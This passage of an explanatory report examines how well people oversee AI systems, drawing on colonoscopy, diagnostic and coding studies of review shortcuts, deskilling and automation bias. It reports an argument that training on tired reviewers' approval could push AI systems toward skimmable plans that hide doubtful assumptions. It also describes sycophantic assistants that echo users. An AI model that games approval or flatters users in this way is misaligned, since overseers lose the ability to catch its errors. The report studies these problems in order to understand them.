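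Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. The developers also put effort into oversight before the work began, by restricting what agents could do, breaking up tasks and drafting plans with them, so someone who reviews less afterwards may not be overseeing less overall. Not everyone used shortcuts for everything. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where mistakes mattered little. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't measure how many errors got through because of the shortcuts.

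### Loss of skill

Attention can recover after a break, but a user who hands over work for months may also lose the skill needed to check it. Losing that skill lowers q, the share of flaws a check finds. If q falls from 80% to 40%, checking is worthwhile only when p, the flaw rate, is above 10%. At a flaw rate of 8%, a user who has lost that much skill is right to stop checking, although it would have been better to keep the skill.

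The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

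That is a large fall for three months, and there are reasons to doubt that AI caused all of it. The study was observational, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for this and still found an effect, but Zhou points out that they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes or an existing trend could also explain the drop. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gives a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

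A more recent trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. They measured skill as the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
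|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the increase among less experienced doctors while they had the tool was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first phase and the last, five got better and two stayed about the same. The trial could have missed a modest effect, particularly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

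Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using the tool, which would make it more like a change in habits of looking than a lost skill. An earlier eye-tracking study, which Zhou and Pedersen's team both mention, found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such a tool. A temporary effect would still matter for oversight, because people supervise an AI system while they are using it.

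Beginners, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior software engineers. The engineers used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, the Python library the tasks required. According to Anthropic, they built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

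*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses the trial to support its own study of programmers, and reports that using AI while learning lowered later performance without it. Engineers who had the AI write or debug the code scored far below those who stayed mentally engaged. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the randomised result, because the groups were small, nobody formally tested the difference, and weaker engineers may have been more likely to hand the work to the AI. A quiz straight after a short task also can't show how months of use would affect an experienced programmer.

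AI can help learners too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with an AI tool later did better colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. A tool that points to a growth on the screen may teach trainees what to look for, but learners may have nothing left to work out when an assistant writes the code for them.

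An organisation could test its staff regularly without AI to find out whether they are losing skill. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose dividing the change in unaided performance by the time between two tests. They tried this measure only in a computer simulation. For the Polish doctors it comes to about −2 percentage points a month, although two measurements can't show whether the fall would have continued.

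### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Some of Anthropic's engineers worried that relying on Claude could erode the coding skills they need to supervise it, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision." One worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to do the work alone, and another sometimes solved problems without Claude to stay sharp. These are employees' accounts to their own employer, and they don't show that anyone's supervision got worse.

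Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue more generally that using an AI agent makes people less able to oversee it over time, a version of Bainbridge's irony of automation. Users have to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, judging whether those actions are safe and keeping track of a long plan, which takes sustained attention and expert knowledge. But using the agent gives them less practice at the work and fewer reasons to look for evidence or consider alternatives.

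The argument adds that training can make this problem worse, because companies train AI systems partly on people's approval. A tired reviewer may approve a plan that glosses over a problem because it reads well, even if an alert reviewer would have rejected it. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training can push the system towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training rewards approval when the real aim is correct work that someone has examined.

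A made-up example shows how a minority of tired reviewers could lead training to favour plans that hide doubtful assumptions. Alert reviewers approve 90% of plans that mention a doubtful assumption and 85% of plans that hide one. Tired reviewers approve 70% of plans that mention one, because the doubt makes them hesitate, and 95% of plans that hide one. Once more than one in six reviews comes from a tired reviewer, plans that hide the assumption have the higher approval rate. Training then favours them, even when most reviewers are alert and prefer plans that mention it.

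*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that describes the loop as a potential one. Each step is plausible, but the paper has no data showing a system completing the whole loop. A developer can also break the loop by rewarding results that don't depend on a reviewer's mood, such as whether the software works a month later. According to the paper, training on people's preferences is acceptable if developers audit approvals against a separate measure of oversight quality.

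The claim that oversight itself erodes skill also goes further than the evidence. The colonoscopy and coding studies looked at people who used AI to do a task, not people whose job was to review the AI's work. A developer who reads every line of an agent's code is practising much of the skill that review requires. The argument is stronger for people who approve work without examining it, which the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited in the paper, suggest is common. Passi is an author of both papers, so they are not entirely independent.

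Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough while agents keep improving. But those improvements may also reduce how much checking agents need.

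### When checking less is the right choice

If the assistant in the first example improves until 3% of its outputs are flawed, a check saves an average of 2.4 minutes but still takes 4. For every 100 outputs, the user now loses 460 minutes by checking everything, including the time lost to flaws that get through, and 300 by checking nothing, so the user should stop checking. Three flaws then get through per 100 outputs, compared with 1.6 when the assistant was worse and the user checked everything. A researcher who counted only missed errors would conclude that oversight had got worse, although the user had made the right decision.

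The same reasoning can apply to skills. One Anthropic engineer admitted to losing some skills but said those skills could come back if necessary, adding, "I just don't need them anymore!" Programmers have given up skills before, such as managing a computer's memory by hand, and most don't miss them.

This defence depends on the user having the right figures. A user who stopped checking because the flaw rate looked like 2% when it was 8% has made a serious mistake, but it feels the same as stopping for good reason. Checking one output in ten at random would help the user tell the difference. This takes an average of 0.4 minutes per output, and over 1,000 outputs it would find about six flaws if the true rate were 8% and about two if it were 3%. The defence is also weaker for rare disasters, because L can be so large that checking is worthwhile even when p is tiny, and few users have seen enough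 disasters to estimate either number.

### What depends on compliance

Most of these mechanisms would arise with any system that usually works. Compliance could make some of them worse, but it could also reduce approval fatigue.

| Mechanism | Needs a compliant assistant? | What compliance could change |
|---|---|---|
| Counting unnoticed flaws as successes | No | Removes objections that would correct the count |
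| Complacency during steady work | No | Makes good and bad work sound alike |
| Approval fatigue | No, it needs frequent prompts | Reduces it, if the agent interrupts less |
| Review shortcuts | No, they come from too much output | Makes the plan look like a safe substitute for the work |
| Loss of skill | No | Gives users fewer reasons to think again |
| Training on careless approval | No | Could itself make assistants more compliant |

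Compliance has its most distinctive effect on q, because many of the flaws that a compliant assistant lets through began as the user's own mistakes. A user who still holds the mistaken belief will miss the flaw when checking. If the retail analyst had spent 20 minutes adding up the refunds again, they would have treated the blanks as dollars again and got the same wrong total. If checks find only 20% of such flaws, checking is worthwhile only when p is above 20%, and the user may stop making checks that would still catch the assistant's own mistakes.

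## What happens when people supervise an AI that errs

Research on the last link, from checking to missed errors, began with simulated flights. Mosier and Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in aviation in the 1990s, and in Skitka's experiment, students with a fallible aid missed events that their gauges clearly showed. Later researchers have largely kept this design. They give people an AI that is wrong on certain cases and some way to detect the errors, then count how many wrong answers people accept. The participants are now often doctors, who receive a diagnosis from the AI instead of a cockpit alert.

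Few of these experiments record how much anyone checked. They mainly show how well people catch errors when the final answer is their responsibility.

### Wrong advice compared with right advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half the doctors got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

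Doctors given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with the unchanged set made the right top choice of diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed set. These averages include the three cases where both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, doctors with the flawed set chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with a seeded error.

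The training did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice, and because the trial had no untrained group, it is unclear whether the training helped. The trial also had no group working without AI. Some doctors who made errors after seeing flawed advice might have made them anyway, and good advice probably raised the other group's scores. The gap between the groups therefore reflects both the harm of bad advice and the missed benefit of good advice.

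The same caution applies to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

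| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a test with a reliable AI would not have shown the difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the ratings right.

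In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), doctors training in breast imaging managed the case correctly in 84.0% of assessments when a language model gave them accurate risk estimates, and in 67.3% when the estimates were deliberately wrong. With the wrong estimates, accuracy fell sharply among doctors early in their training but stayed stable among advanced trainees.

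Experience protected people even more in a Nature Medicine study led by Orson Xu, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as further evidence. A bare rating on a mammogram gives an expert less to test, which might be why experience protected the radiologists less.

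### When wrong advice overturns a correct judgement

To isolate the harm caused by an AI's errors, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with the help of an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

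The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But wrong AI advice also overturned judgements that the experts had got right alone, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. These figures look small compared with the mammogram results, partly because an AI can overturn a correct judgement only when the AI is wrong. If it is usually right, the rate can stay low even among people who defer to it almost every time.

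Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts relied more on the AI. On average, they gave its estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. An expert who first estimated 30% and then saw the AI's estimate of 50% would tend to settle near 40%. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, shifted less toward the AI's estimate.

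The study had no second round without AI. People who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks rarely give exactly the same answer, so ordinary inconsistency may explain a few of the reversals.

### A system that gradually fails

A supervisor also needs to notice when a system that used to work stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI that had supposedly scored 96% in validation tests.

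In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations by hand. They were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They must have accepted about 42% of the AI's recommendations in the last block, because the AI was always wrong there and there were only two possible answers. Their average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, only six people (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, while 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

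Participants partly corrected the failing system, since they were more accurate than the AI in each of the last three blocks. They would have done even better without it, judging by the answers that half of them gave before seeing its recommendations. The accuracy of those unaided answers stayed about the same throughout.

#### Why cognitive forcing did not help

Half of the participants used cognitive forcing, which means they recorded their own judgement before seeing the system's. Someone who has already worked through the evidence should treat the recommendation as a second opinion and be more willing to reject it. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, but performance did not improve overall. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Scores varied widely within each group of 24, so the size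 of that gap is uncertain.

People in the forced group went wrong by giving up correct answers. Their first judgements stayed accurate, but their confidence in those judgements fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves instead of the system because it was advertised as 96% accurate.

If people believed the 96% figure, doubting themselves was reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and disagrees with the AI on a two-option question, so that exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

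(0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 89%

The physician should therefore switch. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the same calculation gives 25%, and the physician should keep the first answer. Cognitive forcing ensures that the physician has an opinion, but it doesn't show whether the AI is still accurate enough to outweigh it.

Physicians could have noticed the drop in reliability from how often they disagreed with the AI. A physician who is right 75% of the time should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about three recordings in ten, but would have disagreed with this one on seven or eight of the last ten. The forced group had committed to an answer each time and could have noticed the change. Yet even when asked directly, only 33% of them said reliability had dropped, compared with 42% of the other group. A running count of disagreements on the screen might have helped,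 but this trial did not test one.

Xu's study provides contrary evidence on the order of judgements. According to Columbia DBMI, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, even if they were experienced doctors. The effect on doctors was particularly strong when the suggestion came with an explanation. A fluent explanation may change what a doctor sees in the image, which a bare "abnormal" can't do. If so, cognitive forcing would be more useful with AI systems that explain their suggestions, as chat assistants do, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

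The heart-sound trial always presented the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. Real systems also rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A slower or patchier failure would probably be harder to notice.

#### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. A hospital that fails the first would have had at least as many correct diagnoses without the supervisor, and one that fails the second would have had more without the AI.

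Participants did not meet both standards in any block. When the AI was 90% accurate, they did worse than the AI. When its accuracy fell, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done alone. Outperforming the AI is easy when it is very bad, and improving on unaided performance is easy when it is very good, so an organisation that reports only one of these standards can look successful without having good oversight.

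### Warnings and traffic lights

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes is much easier than redesigning their work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments, the first with students and the others with people recruited online. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI labelled the first 60 pictures and got ten wrong, all of which had the same narrow 60:40 split. Participants then classified 25 more without the AI.

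The table gives the share of errors on pictures with that split. For the second experiment it averages two subgroups of almost equal size.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
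| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the only significant difference was between people who heard that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and people who heard nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to stress an AI's error rate than its accuracy. The figures fit that conclusion, but the group told the error rate and the group told the accuracy did not differ significantly.

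A general warning reduced errors in the second experiment, but when the third experiment repeated it, the warning did not significantly reduce errors while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while those who had been warned did not. However, the warned and unwarned AI users did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that the warning gave lasting protection is weak.

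The third experiment is more informative about over-reliance itself, because it included a group that worked without the AI. That group got only 4% of these pictures wrong, so most of the errors in the two AI groups came from following the AI, not from lack of skill. Failure to notice that the AI was fallible can't explain the errors either, because more than 80% of people in both AI groups said they had detected errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

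The warning may have had so little effect because most participants learned the same thing without it. People who know that a fifth of the recommendations are wrong still don't know which ones. The participants also had little reason to care about their diagnoses, since they were paid only about £1.30 and the disease was fictional.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) followed up the trial in Pakistan with 72 doctors who had AI training. All received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors deliberately inserted in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the assessments of three language models from different families.

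The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is roughly half the 14-point drop that seeded errors caused in the first trial, although the two trials involved different doctors and different ChatGPT models.

Qazi and colleagues call this a nudge that preserves clinical judgement. It may also work by replacing one AI's judgement with that of three others, since a doctor who rejects every red recommendation is still deferring to a machine. That is sensible if the other models catch the error, and they may easily catch a planted mistake that they had no part in writing. But all four models could share a natural mistake, and the doctor would then see a wrong diagnosis marked green.

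### Checks that raise confidence in a wrong answer

People who check an AI's answer can still miss an error, and may even become more confident in it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias* as a problem of scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They gave 106 UK freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants rated how likely each was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer and rated them again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, before giving a final rating. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its true accuracy was 75%.

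Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Half of the participants had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Both groups would have been about as accurate if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

Many participants treated a search that found no contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards" the AI's answer. Such a search does justify a small rise in confidence. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and their research would expose one in five wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find no contradiction, they should be 79% sure.

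But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall. One search in five would expose the error and reduce confidence to zero, while the other four would leave it at 79%, for an average of 63%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they overestimated how often their research would expose errors. Someone who believes that their research would expose four wrong answers in five will be 94% sure that an answer is right after finding no error.

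The research helped somewhat, because people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. But they had only 20 minutes to learn about surgery or Lojban, and experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions would have pointed a beginner towards the right answer. Unlike the retail analyst, who could open the refund file and see the British addresses, these participants often could not have recognised the contradicting evidence if they had found it.

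Doctors can also overlook evidence that takes no special knowledge to understand. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had doctors treat 60 imaginary patients for an imaginary disease. An AI labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and the doctors could have discovered this because they learned straight after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

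In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups, when the right answer was zero.

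The doctors' choices made it harder to see that the treatment had no effect. In the second experiment, they treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those recovered. About five of the seven or so untreated patients also recovered. The recovery rates were about the same, but 16 recoveries after treatment make a stronger impression than five without it. People who act on an AI's advice may therefore collect evidence that seems to support it.

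Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable, because the doctors knew nothing else about the disease or the patients and their profession trains them to follow established classifications. This explains the first few treatments better than the final ratings, which came after 60 results.

### When people rely on the AI too little

People also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors a language model along with their usual references and others only the references. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without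 it. Doctors with the model missed most of that possible gain, although a model may do better on tidy written cases than with real patients.

Recchia and colleagues found a smaller loss in an earlier experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% of the questions right, while people who could talk to it as much as they liked got 69%. Participants in the first block of the heart-sound trial also did worse than the AI they were using, scoring 81% when it was 90% accurate.

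A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, suggests that whether adding a person helps depends on who is better at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. When the people were better, the combination usually did better than either alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and today's models are better than people at many more tasks.

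People working with an AI may outperform it without catching its errors. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people using a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they did not talk to the model. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows 30 answers out of 100 and the model gets 70% of any set right. The person supplies 30 correct answers and the model supplies 49 of the other 70, so together they score 79%. That is nine points more than the model alone, but the person has accepted all 21 of the model's errors on the questions they couldn't answer.

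Evidence from clinics is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than chance at telling their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. The doctors apparently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, a risk that laboratory studies might suggest. But we can't tell from the similarity of the notes how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

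### Whether people correct an AI more than a colleague

If people distrust machines, they might correct an AI more readily than a human colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher read a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and then gave their own grade. The researchers told some teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. A list next to the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair grade. This was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient.

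When a suggested grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. Their own grades were on average 1.58 points away from the fair grade with the AI label and 1.38 points away with the human label, a difference of about 14%, or 22% after statistical adjustment. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that people correct an AI more than a colleague.

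The label also matters less than the suggestion itself. Teachers with a harsh suggestion from a colleague missed the fair grade by 1.38 points, and the AI label added only a fifth of a point to that error. Because the answers were already marked, difficulty in judging the work can explain very little of the error, although some teachers may have had their own views about how many points each answer deserved.

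Goulas et al. attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. That explanation is shaky, because teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations.

In an earlier study, as in the experiments on personal advice by Cheng and colleagues, people thought less of an AI without being less influenced by it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 doctors eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but some doctors believed it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, but the label had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses.

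The X-ray study gave each doctor wrong advice on only two cases, too few to identify which doctors are gullible and which resist wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% got both cases wrong and 28% got both right. Luck could produce almost the same split, since if every radiologist had an even chance on each case, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right, which mostly reflects a lower chance of success on each case.

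### What the trials varied

The researchers changed many features of the AI and the task, but none of them changed how compliant the AI was.

| What the researchers varied | Trials |
|---|---|
| Whether the advice was right | The first trial in Pakistan, the mammogram and breast-imaging studies, the X-ray study |
| How reliable the AI was over time | Schlicker and colleagues |
| Whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's answer | Schlicker and colleagues, Xu's skin study |
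| Warnings about errors | Vicente and Matute |
| Accuracy ratings for each recommendation | Qazi and colleagues |
| Help with research | Recchia and colleagues |
| Time pressure | Rosbach and colleagues |
| Whether the advice carried an AI or a human label | Goulas and colleagues, the X-ray study |

In most of these trials, the AI gave a fixed verdict regardless of what the person thought, so it couldn't be agreeable, but people still accepted its errors. People can therefore defer to wrong output even when the assistant isn't compliant, and if a company made its assistant less agreeable, users could still miss many of its mistakes.

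The errors also differ from those a compliant assistant would cause. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the AI contradicted every participant whose first answer was correct. A sycophantic assistant would have repeated each participant's first answer, right or wrong. Participants would then have scored about as well as they did unaided, and better than they did with the AI that contradicted them. But they would have become more confident in their mistakes, which these trials were not designed to detect.

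## Whether an assistant that objects protects oversight

An assistant that pushes back, by objecting, correcting the user or asking a question, probably catches mistakes that a compliant assistant might let through. It is much less certain that pushback keeps people able to catch mistakes themselves, and a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 gives some reason to doubt it.

### The case for pushback

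An objection can expose a flaw that the user would never have looked for, as a question about the British shops would have done for the retail analyst. It also interrupts habit, giving a user who has approved forty results in a row a reason to slow down and a specific doubt to check. This only works if objections are fairly rare, because frequent prompts can lead to approval fatigue. Agreement is also more informative from an assistant that sometimes disagrees, as the earlier comparison with an independent judge showed.

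Few trials have tested these benefits. In the debugging study by Bo and colleagues, students did much better with the chatbot that corrected them, probably because its advice was better rather than because they became more vigilant. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant lowered people's trust, which might have led them to check more, but the researchers did not record whether it did.

Another approach is to add a critic to an ordinary adviser. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave groups an AI recommendation and a chatbot that objected to either the recommendation or the group's majority view. They found some evidence that objections to the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it, usually without much extra effort. In that design the critic is separate from the system it criticises,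 whereas an everyday assistant that objects to the user's plan usually has its own plan, with no separate critic to challenge it.

People don't necessarily resent disagreement. When Park and colleagues let people choose between advisers, people preferred one that used their own values to argue for the opposite decision. Users may therefore be more willing to consider an assistant's objection if it relates to something they already care about, such as sending the finance director a correct total.

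### What users learn from silence

Once an assistant objects to some things, users may read its silence as approval. Take the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 100 of them flawed, and an assistant that flags 80% of the flawed tasks and 5% of the sound ones. Only 2.3% of the tasks it doesn't flag are flawed, which is below the 5% at which checking became worthwhile in the earlier calculation. A user who knew these figures would be right to stop checking the unflagged tasks.

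The next table shows how many flawed tasks get through, depending on how many of the remaining flaws the user catches.

| Assistant | Flaws the user catches without a warning | Flawed tasks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Never objects | 70% | 3% of all tasks |
| Never objects | 30% | 7% |
| Objects | None | 2% |
| Objects | 30% | 1.4% |
| Objects | 70% | 0.6% |

These figures assume that the user fixes every flaw the assistant points out, and that the flaws it misses are no harder for a person to find than the ones it catches. The second assumption is optimistic, because a flaw the assistant misses may well be subtle.

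A careful user of the silent assistant finds 70 of the 100 flaws and lets flaws through in 3% of tasks. A user of the objecting assistant who checks nothing finds no flaws without help, but lets them through in only 2% of tasks. Results can therefore improve while human oversight shrinks, and an employer who counts only the errors that get through won't notice the decline.

The loss becomes apparent when the assistant gets worse. If an update cuts the share of flaws it flags from 80% to 40%, then 6% of tasks get through flawed when the user checks nothing, compared with 1.8% when the user still catches 70% of the flaws the assistant misses. The user who checks nothing is also unlikely to notice the change, because the drop in objections looks like an improvement in the instructions.

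If an assistant's objections lead a careful user to stop checking, the assistant must flag more than 70% of flaws to match that user's results with the silent assistant. Few users know what share of flaws their assistant flags, and that share may change as they use it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study in which models often agreed with people more when given information from earlier conversations with them. If that is common, an assistant's silence becomes less informative the longer someone uses the assistant.

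Some software developers already treat a change as approved if an AI reviewer raises no objection. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer who blogs as paddo examined 51 cases from their own logs in which a second AI model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model reported a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). These logs can't give a general error rate, because they come from one person, the second model may have raised false alarms, and the developer may have used it mainly on difficult changes.

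Anthropic's programmers seem to be in a situation like the one in the table. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and other copies of Claude look for bugs and vote on which findings are real. According to paddo, the number of accepted changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. Hardly anyone on a large software project ever had one, so this is less alarming than it sounds. But teams undo only the bad changes that somebody notices, so a fall in the share of undone changes is weaker evidence of quality when people understand less of the code.

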